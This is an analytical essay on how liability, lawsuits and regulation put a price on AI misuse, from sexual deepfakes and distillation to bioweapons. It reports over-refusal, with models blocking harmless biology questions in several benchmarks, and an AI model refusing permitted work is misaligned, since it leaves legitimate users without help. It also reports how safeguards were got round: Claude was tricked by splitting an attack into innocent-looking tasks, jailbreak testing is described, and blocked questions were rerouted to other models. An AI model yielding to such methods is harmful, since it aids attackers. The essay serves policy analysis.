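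A law could bind developers that would never sign an agreement, and they wouldn't have to trust each other. OpenAI reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would make developers submit new models to independent evaluators. Evaluators could discover a weak filter before it attracts any customers to its developer. But if an American law covered only American developers, people could still download an open-weight model from abroad.

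## Which kinds of misuse the market prices

The market prices a kind of misuse when enough of its harm becomes a cost to the AI developer that prevention is worth the expense. Fraud, propaganda and fake nude images can all be made with the same product, but they expose its developer to very different costs. A woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her may sue within weeks, while a voter who reads a fake post will probably never learn that a chatbot wrote it. One can tell roughly which kinds of misuse the market prices by asking a few questions about the harm.

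### Five tests

1. Is the harm visible to someone who might complain?
2. Can that person trace it to a particular product?
3. Does it arrive soon, while the developer still sells the model?
4. Is the victim a customer, or able to sue the developer?
5. Does a law or a private rule, such as an app store's, penalise the developer?

The answers combine roughly like this:

returned share ≈ chance that someone notices the harm × chance that they trace it to the product × part of the harm that the developer then pays for.

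If people notice 90% of fake nudes, trace 90% of those to a product and make its developer pay for 30% of the harm from the traced cases, developers pay for about 24% of all the harm from fake nudes (all percentages in this paragraph are invented). If people notice 80% of frauds but trace only 5% of those, the same 30% means developers pay for only 1.2% of the harm from fraud. Delay reduces these shares further, because a developer that discounts future costs at 20% a year would treat a 24% share due in five years like a share of about 10% today.

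The fourth and fifth tests affect the last term in the formula. A fixed penalty can push the returned share above 100%, because a fine per image doesn't depend on how much harm the image caused.

The table applies the tests to eight kinds of misuse. The entries are judgements about the products and laws of late 2026.

| Misuse | Visible? | Traceable to the product? | Soon? | Victim a customer or able to sue? | Penalty for the developer? | Priced |
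|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children, or of adults who did not agree | Yes, when public | Often | Within days | Able to sue | Yes, and growing | Strongly |
| Copied characters and famous faces | Yes | Usually | Within days | Able to sue, with good lawyers | Yes | Strongly |
| Distillation | To the developer | Yes, by the developer | Within months | The developer is the victim | None needed | Strongly |
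| Fraud | To the victim | Seldom | Within weeks | Sometimes a customer | Falls mostly on the swindler | Partly |
| Cyberattack | Often | Seldom, unless the developer discloses it | Days to months | Often a customer | Falls mostly on the attacker | Partly |
| Covert influence campaigns | Hidden by design | Seldom | Slowly | No particular victim | Hardly any | Weakly |
| Surveillance of dissidents | Hidden by design | Seldom | Varies | Rarely able to sue | Hardly any | Weakly |
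| Biological weapons | After an attack | Perhaps never | Perhaps after years | Too many victims to compensate | Small beside the harm | Weakly |

### Sexual images of real people

American federal law mainly penalises publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 bans knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent if the publisher intends or causes harm (The National Law Review, *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). The ban includes AI-generated images. The Act also requires websites and apps that mainly host users' material to remove such an image within 48 hours of a request from the person shown.

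The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rule on 19 May 2026 and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. It reminded 15 large platforms, including X, of their duties. It also warned 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which undress people in photographs, that they seemed to have no removal process.

These rules put less pressure on a developer that delivers each image privately to the user who asked for it, since the user does the publishing. The European Union went further and regulated the systems themselves. The European Parliament's *AI Act* summarises the new rule, which bans companies from selling an AI system that can make such material unless it has adequate technical safeguards against it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as planned. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the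 maximum fine for a company at €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Seven percent of the 2025 revenue of Musk's AI division alone would be about $224 million.

It is still unclear what counts as "adequate", because the European Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until January 2027. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps on their services, so it may put as much pressure on these gatekeepers as on developers.

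The EU ban also shows how quickly a scandal can lead to legal consequences. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. EU governments and the Parliament added one in March 2026, two months after the Grok images, and it applied before the end of the year.

Minnesota's penalty may be the harshest. State law allows up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use of a nudifying tool (Gantert, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*). At the maximum, 2,000 violations would cost a developer $1 billion. xAI sued in July to block the law, which suggests it took the threat seriously.

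### The lawsuits over Grok

The first class action over Grok's altered images shows how quickly a victim can act when the harm is public and openly linked to the product. A South Carolina woman posted a clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January and found Grok's altered version the next day. More than a hundred people saw the picture, and she says X refused to remove it when she complained. She sued three weeks after finding it. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, lists 11 legal claims in her suit, including product liability, negligence and defamation. In September the judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Konnath (2026) reports in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

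Other lawsuits followed. According to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*, 16 plaintiffs, including the city of Baltimore, had sued before Virginia and Oregon did in November. The two were the first states to sue, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*.

The two states rely on consumer protection law. They argue that the company misled its own users about Grok's safeguards, and so wronged its customers as well as the strangers who were harmed. Virginia's complaint, quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", meant to win users for a lagging product. Both states want the company to pay penalties and give up its profits from the alleged violations. Losing those profits would cancel the advantage a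 developer gains from having looser safeguards than its rivals, which an ordinary fine may not do.

The allegations remain unproven. The company, which SpaceX renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, told Gantert that it screens every prompt and finished image, and that the people who made the pictures broke its rules and worked around its safeguards.

Other legal arguments from SpaceX's AI subsidiary could considerably reduce the returned share if courts accept them. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing the company over sexualised images of her, in one of the first cases to test whether a company is liable for an AI system's design. The company replied that some of the images were too obviously fictitious to breach her privacy, and that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts" (Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK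 lawmaker’s lawsuit*). The US Justice Department also argued in August that only users are to blame.

A developer can also put another company between itself and the victim. Three Tennessee teenagers say that someone made sexual images of them with another company's app, which ran on Grok. Their suit, reported in SFist's *Teens Sue xAI, Allege Grok Was Used to Create Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026), accuses xAI of licensing its technology to outside developers in a way that shielded it from liability. One plaintiff wanted allowing such images to be a decision that "does not make any business sense anymore", which is roughly what it means for the market to price misuse.

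xAI has also gone to court itself. It sued the commentator Ashley St. Clair for breaking its terms of service by bringing her case over Grok images in New York, and a Texas judge refused to dismiss that suit in October (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). A victim who has an X account may therefore have to fight over where she can sue before any court considers the images. In July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, the company sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Developers could use such suits to recover some of what they owe to victims, but few users could pay much.

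AI companies have a strong financial incentive to prevent misuse involving sexual images, mainly because lawmakers and courts have been raising the cost of allowing it since January. The final cost depends on cases that nobody has yet won.

### Copied characters and famous faces

A film studio can easily recognise its own cartoon characters, and it already has lawyers who can sue. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, without proof of what the owner lost. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. That settlement concerned how the company had obtained copies of the books, not users' requests, but developers could see from it how much a copyright claim can cost.

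OpenAI launched its Sora video app on 30 September 2025, and users quickly filled it with famous characters. OpenAI had left it to copyright owners to object if they wanted their characters kept out. On 3 October, Altman announced that owners would get more control, closer to a system in which OpenAI needs their permission first. Later that month, the company stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request.

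xAI took more than seven months to act on reports that Grok was undressing women. The delay can't be explained by the amount of harm, since a stranger's fake nude hurts its subject far more than an unauthorised cartoon hurts a studio. But a studio can threaten an expensive lawsuit on the day it sees the video, and most of the women could not. Private people whose faces appear in a harmless but unwanted video have even less leverage.

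### Distillation

Developers often distil their own models, training cheaper models on the originals' answers, but they forbid rivals to do the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages almost 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might produce, so the pattern across accounts is more useful for detecting distillation than the activity of any single account.

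The problem grew after that disclosure in February. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a later report in which Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly sent some of its customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and used the exchanges for training.

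The American government largely supports the developers' account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes how they avoid detection. They spread requests over several cloud providers, share premium subscriptions among teams of programmers and buy access through resellers called "transfer stations". China rejects the accusations.

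A developer loses sales to distillation, so it has a reason to prevent it even without the threat of a lawsuit or scandal. That incentive may even be stronger than the public interest justifies, because when a rival uses its model's answers to sell a cheaper model, the developer loses money but the rival's customers gain. Anthropic argues that the copies also lose the original's safeguards, which would harm everyone. That harm is an externality, and the developer would have the same commercial reason to stop distillation without it.

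As expected, developers have acted against misuse that threatens their own business. Anthropic made distillation one of the three areas that Claude Fable 5's classifiers covered at launch. The company's restriction on AI research also made some answers worse for potential rivals. Leading American developers agreed earlier in 2026 to work together against distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). They have found it harder to agree on a common standard for safeguards that mostly protect other people.

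Even a strong incentive to prevent misuse doesn't guarantee success. Tom's Hardware notes that foreign companies also buy logs of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts, and no filter can distinguish those conversations from ordinary use as they happen.

### Fraud

A pensioner who is swindled notices that his money is gone, often within days, but he can't tell from the scammer's message which chatbot wrote it. Police who catch the scammer may find the chatbot account on his computer, but by then they have little reason to pursue the developer because they already have the culprit.

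Fraud filters also produce many false positives, because a good scam resembles ordinary business. A fake demand for payment and a real one may differ only in the account number. A strict filter would annoy companies that write real demands and people who paste in a suspicious message to ask whether it is genuine. Developers can do better by watching for patterns, such as one account that writes to hundreds of people under different names.

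Some of the cost of misuse returns to AI developers through their customers. Banks, for example, buy AI models and often have to compensate their own customers who lose money to fraud. But no single bank has much reason to pay for monitoring that also protects its competitors.

### Cyberattack

Victims of a cyberattack can often tell that someone broke in but not which model helped. The model's developer may be the only one who knows. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude for a large hacking campaign. They had tricked Claude by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

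*AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, argues that a company that reports misuse may face a lower valuation and closer attention from regulators, while competitors that keep quiet lose nothing. If so, a developer can keep its returned share low by saying nothing, and may even prefer not to look for misuse.

The argument is plausible, but the commentary gives no example of an AI developer that lost money this way. Anthropic has continued to publish such reports. Its September 2026 report covers state-sponsored malware, surveillance tools and software for drones and missiles, according to Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. These reports can also work as advertising, since they show corporate buyers that the company watches for intruders. Anthropic is preparing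 to go public, which may soon answer the commentary's question of whether it would behave differently as a listed company.

The government has penalized cyber misuse more heavily than customers have. After Amazon jailbroke Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department's order kept the model off the market for more than two weeks, without any victim having to prove damage. A developer that has lost all sales of its best model will probably pay for a strict filter, even if it can't estimate how likely another order is.

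Strict cyber filters mostly inconvenience defenders, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. A company that buys a model to protect its network could be harmed by weak filters, but it notices the problems strict filters cause every day.

### Influence campaigns and surveillance

A covert influence campaign works only if readers believe that ordinary people wrote the posts. Researchers who expose one usually start from accounts on a social network, and they can seldom tell from the posts which model wrote them. The harm is spread over millions of voters, and none of them could prove in court what they had lost.

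Developers still ban such campaigns when they find them, partly because a ban costs so little. Suppose a campaign does $1 million of harm and the developer bears 0.01% of it, or $100. A purely commercial developer would close the campaign's accounts if an automated system could do it for $50 without locking out honest customers, but it would not pay an investigator $5,000 to look for a campaign that nobody had reported. Commercial incentives can therefore support some action against misuse that costs the developer little, as long as the safeguard is cheap and harms few customers.

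People under surveillance are even worse off, because they may not know that anyone is watching. The Free Press Journal describes a user of Moonshot's Kimi chatbot whom Anthropic judged likely to have links to the Chinese military. The user asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally, and Moonshot passed the question to Claude. The tracked person could hardly sue a company that doesn't offer its service in China. Anthropic reported the case in its account of Moonshot's distillation, so a safeguard against misuse that costs a company money can occasionally reveal misuse that doesn't.

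The customer for surveillance may also be a government with a large budget. A developer that refuses such a customer can lose sales, as Anthropic did when it would not let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

Biological weapons fail most of the tests for different reasons. Everyone would notice an epidemic, but investigators might never connect it to a chatbot, and no developer could pay for more than a tiny part of the damage.

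### Whether developers behave as the ranking predicts

If commercial incentives alone determined safeguards, developers would guard most strictly against sexual images, copied characters and distillation, less strictly against fraud and cyberattacks, and least strictly against influence campaigns, surveillance and biological misuse. In practice, they follow this order only partly.

The ranking is most accurate about how quickly companies respond. OpenAI changed Sora's rules within days, and Anthropic had a distillation filter in Fable less than four months after it first complained publicly about distillation. Both companies were reacting to existing losses or threats. But the ranking is badly wrong about when biology filtering began, since Anthropic was blocking some questions about biological weapons before anyone had reported an attack that a chatbot made possible.

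The strictness of safeguards follows prices less closely. According to Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had no safeguards to block cyberattacks, although Anthropic had "long used" classifiers against bioweapons questions. For Fable, it made both filters strict. In its tests, the cybersecurity classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on attacks. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would defeat the filter on almost any request, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic has since relaxed both filters. The public model may again search for software vulnerabilities, but most biology research remains blocked.

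Public refusal benchmarks can't show which category a developer guards most strictly. If a model declines 20% of harmless questions about hacking and 5% of those about fraud, its developer may care more about hacking, or the hacking questions may look more dangerous. By a rough estimate, cybersecurity caused three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, but that probably reflects how many programmers use the model. The Reuters comparison of Grok with three rivals is more useful because all four received nearly the same requests. It suggests that companies can differ greatly even under much the same laws.

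No developer seems to publish what it spends on preventing each kind of misuse, but Anthropic's reports of outside testing give some indication. Anthropic estimates that testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking its 2025 weapons filter, compared with 1,000 or more on Fable's cybersecurity filter. Although the two tests had different rules and companies choose which tests to publicise, more of the documented effort went into the weapons filter, which is the less profitable safeguard.

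xAI is the clearest exception in the other direction, because it left a strongly priced misuse almost unguarded. Timing explains part of this. When reporters first noticed the problem in May 2025, the FTC was a year away from enforcing the removal rule, the EU ban did not exist and no state had sued. xAI could reasonably have expected a low price, and permissive images may have been attracting users. Musk's liking for few restrictions probably mattered too. Developers act on the costs they expect, so a penalty that arrives a year after the decision can compensate victims but can't have prevented the original harm.

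Anthropic's biology safeguards are harder to reconcile with the ranking. Besides running the filter, the company investigated five cases of risky biological research between late 2025 and mid-2026, Leong reports. It banned accounts and limited suspicious users to older, weaker models. It also kept the researchers' names out of its public report, in case some of the work was legitimate, and so gave up much of the publicity it might have gained from the investigations. Nobody had sued Anthropic over a pathogen, and the filter was blocking biologists at drug companies it wanted as customers.

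## Why bioweapons uplift is barely priced, and why some developers guard against it anyway

Uplift is the help a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what he could get from other tools. If a chatbot gave a terrorist enough uplift to start an epidemic, the harm could be many times what its developer is worth, so the developer could pay for only a small part of it even if it lost everything. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore spend little on preventing this. Anthropic and some of its rivals spend a good deal on it, even though their safeguards annoy biologists who are paying customers.

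### A firm can't lose more than it owns

A defendant is judgment-proof when he can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident will treat it as a $30,000 accident, because he can't lose more than that. Companies face the same limit. In another of Shavell's examples, a utility with $100 million in assets may spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm.

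An invented example shows how much this could matter for AI. Suppose an epidemic started with a chatbot's help would do $10 trillion of harm, and a biology filter reduces the chance of one this year by 1 in 10,000. The filter's value to society is

$10 trillion × 1/10,000 = $1 billion.

The developer is worth $1 trillion, and there is a 10% chance that a court would hold it liable for the epidemic. The filter's value to the developer is

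$1 trillion × 10% × 1/10,000 = $10 million.

If the filter costs $30 million a year in computing, staff and lost sales, the developer loses $20 million by running it, even though everyone else gains nearly $1 billion.

The returned share here is 1% because the developer can pay only a tenth of the harm and has only a one-in-ten chance of having to pay at all. Economists have often treated these as one problem, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating them. The distinction is useful because the two problems have different solutions. If investigators could always trace an epidemic to the right chatbot, the filter would save the developer $100 million and pay for itself, although the developer still couldn't compensate most victims.

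The gain also depends on how much the developer is worth. A developer worth $250 billion, the value that the SpaceX deal put on xAI, would gain only $2.5 million from the same filter. One worth $3 trillion would gain $30 million and break even, so the limit loosens as AI companies become more valuable. But a company's market value mostly reflects the profits that investors expect, and those profits might disappear in a catastrophe before any victim could collect damages.

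### Why insurers and customers don't fill the gap

A developer could insure itself against claims larger than its assets, but it has little reason to. In the example, nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward harm the developer could not have paid for anyway. Shavell concludes that such a company may rationally insure against only part of the harm it could cause, or buy no insurance.

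Insurers aren't eager to sell such cover either, and some American insurers have sought to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Insurers normally estimate a risk from past claims, and nobody has made a claim over an epidemic that a chatbot helped to start. Older attacks are a poor substitute. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes how members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984, hoping to keep voters away from a county election. The cult had its own laboratory and no help from a chatbot, so insurers can't use the case to estimate how much difference such help would have made.

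Customers could demand protection, as banks do against fraud, but those who care most about a model's answers about pathogens are biologists, whose work the filters obstruct. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 tasks adapted from published research. One was to design small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and agent software, and Anthropic's Opus models refused the most.

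Those refusals protected the public less than one might hope. Wintermute and colleagues also set 46 tasks with a concealed hazard, such as an ordinary-looking request to produce a protein that the attached file revealed to be a toxin. The agents refused between 1% and 62% of these tasks, and nearly every combination refused legitimate work more often than hidden hazards. Combinations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the filters mostly react to alarming words. A biologist who writes openly about pathogens is more likely to trigger them than someone who hides what he is making.

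### Whether the price is low because the risk is low

A sceptic can accept all this and still think that developers spend too much on biology filters. Much of the relevant knowledge is already in libraries and on the internet, and growing a virus also takes skill that people learn through hands-on practice. AI companies have an interest in describing their models as dangerously capable. Nobody has documented an epidemic that was started with a chatbot's help.

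The sceptic's best evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of the question. Novices attempted laboratory work relevant to virology, with or without AI models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) points out that so many people failed in both groups that the trial had little chance of detecting a difference, and that participants with models showed some signs of doing better on individual steps. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. It is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within its time limit, but it can't show how much a 2026 model would help someone who already knows how to work in a laboratory.

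Anthropic responds to the point about libraries by arguing that the internet is full of contradictory information, and that a website can't help when something goes wrong halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. It says a good enough model could sort reliable advice from unreliable and supply practical knowledge that experts seldom write down.

In August 2026 Anthropic went further and wrote that its assessments show Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning help unavailable elsewhere. A month later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was more guarded. It said the company's 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For current models the evidence was "no longer certain", so Anthropic had restricted them as a precaution. The second version is easier to defend, since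 no outside trial has measured Fable's uplift.

The September report is more useful as evidence of demand. In May, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but a military research institute would do the work. The request came through a platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not sell, and the platform's operators began sending blocked questions to other companies' more permissive models. In another case, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, which did mostly clerical work.

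The filters did not stop everything. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifier let it through because the work aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help strengthen one. Anthropic does not claim that any of these researchers intended harm or that the cases are signs of an imminent attack. A sceptic could add that professionals with their own laboratories might have done the research without Claude.

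None of this shows how likely a catastrophe is. A low price would be poor evidence that the risk is low, because the limit on liability leaves much of the potential harm out of the price. If the epidemic in the example did $100 trillion of harm instead of $10 trillion, the filter would be worth $10 billion to society but still only $10 million to the developer.

On the same figures, a $30 million filter is worthwhile for society if it reduces the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 3 in a million, but worthwhile for the developer only if the reduction is more than 3 in 10,000. A sceptic who thinks the reduction is smaller than 3 in a million is right to oppose the filter, but anyone who puts it between the two thresholds should support the filter, even though a profit-seeking developer would switch it off. Laboratory trials can test whether models help people with particular steps,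 but no trial can directly measure probabilities this small.

### How developers' biological safeguards compare

Richter (2026) made an early attempt at a comparison in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, putting harmless science questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark. He scored the answers by counting the figures in them. Claude wrongly blocked three questions on topics such as bacterial growth and storing protein samples. Richter then got weapons-related help from Gemini in several conversations, including one about the poison ricin that he held without logging in to an account. Gemini's answers are worrying, but they can't be used to rank the developers because he did not try those conversations on the other models. Counting figures also rewards long answers more than safe ones.

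Marshall and colleagues, mostly at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ran a far better test. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. The researchers asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times, and used three other models to judge whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. They tested four leading models again on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run.

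| Model | Developer | Risky questions refused, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B (open-weight) | OpenAI | 47.1% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | Z.ai | 33.4% | |
| Three Mistral models | Mistral | 9.1–10.2% | |
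| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | DeepSeek | 5.6% | |

Anthropic's strictness also made its model less helpful with harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky questions, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes were mainly on harmless questions close to dangerous subjects. Gemini's results suggest that a developer can avoid much of this problem. Its refusals of risky questions rose by 28 points between the two runs, while the share of harmless questions it answered hardly changed.

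The percentages measure willingness to answer, which is only part of safety. The researchers asked their questions directly, without jailbreaks, so a model could score well and still be easy to jailbreak. They did not check whether answers were correct, so a useless answer from a weak model counts as badly as a useful one from a strong model. *RefusalBench* (2026) likewise argues that refusal rates misrank leading models on biology.

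Even a good score may not hold for an open-weight model, because further training can remove its safeguards. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that researchers have already done this and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents. A developer can make this harder by leaving dangerous papers out of the training data. Work by the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that models built this way resist such tampering much better. But if the developer leaves out too much, the model will also be worse at ordinary biology, which legitimate users want.

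Someone Claude refuses to help can ask another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, and consulting five more models raised the total only to 388. Anthropic's filter still keeps the company's own, more capable models from helping.

### Why some developers pay anyway

Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers make up around 5% of the total cost of running its models, though the company's newer design should be cheaper. Anthropic says it blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5 at launch because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". A company might say this whatever its real motive, so its behaviour is better evidence of that motive.

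Fear of scandal doesn't explain much of that behaviour. In the tests by Marshall and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of the risky questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. A journalist could embarrass Anthropic with a screenshot of either model's answers. Yet the company concentrated its strongest safeguards on the models it considered most capable of helping an attacker, in line with its Responsible Scaling Policy. That makes sense if it was worried about the attack itself, or about keeping a public promise.

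Those two motives are hard to separate, because the people who worried about attacks also wrote the promise. The clearest test would be a case in which the policy allowed a weaker safeguard and the company chose a stronger one at its own expense. The broad filter on Fable comes close, since Anthropic was trying to sell to drug companies when it acted and, by its own account, the evidence of danger was uncertain. In at least one other area, its leaders were willing to risk billions of dollars for a conviction, when they refused to drop two restrictions for the Defense Department.

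Fear of regulation may explain why most leading developers have some biological safeguards, but it can't easily explain why those safeguards differ. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI sell in many of the same countries under much the same rules, yet the refusal rates of their leading models initially ranged from 45.5% to 94.9%. The Commerce Department's order against Fable can't explain Anthropic's biology filter either, because the order concerned hacking and came three days after the company launched the filter. The order may, however, have made Anthropic slower to relax its safeguards.

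The most plausible selfish motive is fear that one disaster would close the industry. A government might shut down all the leading developers after an AI-assisted epidemic, without waiting to find out whose model had helped. If the invented developer put the chance of this at 50%, its filter would save it

$1 trillion × 50% × 1/10,000 = $50 million,

which is more than the $30 million cost. A developer with no concern for strangers could therefore choose to run the filter.

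If this fear were the main motive, the companies with the most to lose should be the strictest. Google has large businesses besides AI and would suffer badly from a crackdown, but its Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12% of the risky questions. A developer with this fear might also not act on it, because it can hope that its rivals will prevent the disaster, or expect them to cause it whatever it does. Anthropic shared its findings on the virology platform with other developers, which is consistent with worry about either the whole industry or an epidemic.

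Grok's results fit poorly with several of these explanations. xAI resisted restricting sexual images that had brought it lawsuits and bans, yet in the first run Grok 4.20 refused more risky biology questions than any other non-Anthropic model. xAI's leaders may consider pathogens more serious than sexual images. Refusing questions about pathogens may also lose xAI little revenue if few of its customers are virologists.

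The evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic is unusually strict mainly because it believes the risk is serious, and its published policy makes that belief harder to abandon. There is much less evidence about the other developers' motives. Internal budgets or meeting minutes would help clarify why developers adopt these safeguards, as would seeing whether Anthropic keeps paying for its biology safeguards if it goes public as planned.

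### Ways to create a price

The choice of liability rule can matter a lot even if developers still cannot pay for a catastrophe. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Shavell found that limited assets then weaken the incentive for care less than they do under strict liability.

Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe in the example is 10 in 10,000 without the filter and 9 in 10,000 with it. Under strict liability the filter saves the developer $10 million, as before. Under a negligence rule, if courts accept the filter as reasonable care, it removes the developer's liability altogether. That saves it

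$1 trillion × 10% × 10/10,000 = $100 million,

so it will pay $30 million for the filter. But the courts would have to decide how good a biology filter must be, and a standard that is too low would free developers from liability without protecting anybody.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a model causes modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. If there were 1,000 such cases for every $10 trillion catastrophe, punitive damages of $10 billion per case would cover the expected harm, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay that.

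This works better for accidents than for bioweapons. A malfunctioning AI agent may cause many small accidents before a large one, but a failed terrorist plot often injures no one who could sue. Judges would also have to depart from current practice, since the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times compensatory damages.

Compulsory insurance would make the most difference for small developers. If the law required $100 billion of cover, a start-up worth $1 billion could pay for 100 times as much harm as before, while a developer worth $1 trillion could already have paid that much. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such rules can keep companies with few assets out of a business. The rules improve safety only when insurers can see how careful a customer is. An insurer that can't tell a strong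 biology filter from a weak one has to charge both developers the same, and the developer with the weak filter then has even less reason to improve it.

Governments would collect a tax in advance, so it would not depend on tracing an attack or be limited by what a developer could pay afterwards. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, suggest a tax, similar to a carbon tax, on AI products according to how much they might contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Developers could reduce their bill by improving safeguards or contributing to work against proliferation, and countries could offer trade benefits to responsible companies. However, nobody can yet measure a model's contribution to the chance of an epidemic the way inspectors measure a power station's emissions, and Pan and Cheng concede that it may not be possible to calculate the impact exactly.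 A crude tax on the most capable models might still be better than none, but it would reward good safeguards only if officials could recognise them.

Mandatory audits don't require an estimate of the harm, because an auditor could check whether a filter blocks an agreed set of dangerous requests. The audits should also check that the filter lets harmless requests through, or developers could pass by blocking biology altogether. Auditors would have to repeat the tests often. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on risky questions was 15 percentage points lower in Marshall and colleagues' second run than in their first, so a certificate from the spring would have been misleading by July.

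California and New York have so far relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons. They must also report serious safety incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking their own published policy. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but a developer can write an undemanding policy and follow it. A developer that saved $30 million by dropping its filter might also be willing to pay a $1 million fine. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

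The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its code of practice lists biological weapons among them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, that is $900 million, so even a 10% chance of the maximum fine would justify spending $30 million on a filter. Regulators could impose the fine without waiting for an epidemic or tracing one to a model. But the code lets developers define their own levels of risk, so the threat of a fine depends on whether European officials are willing to reject definitions that are too lenient.
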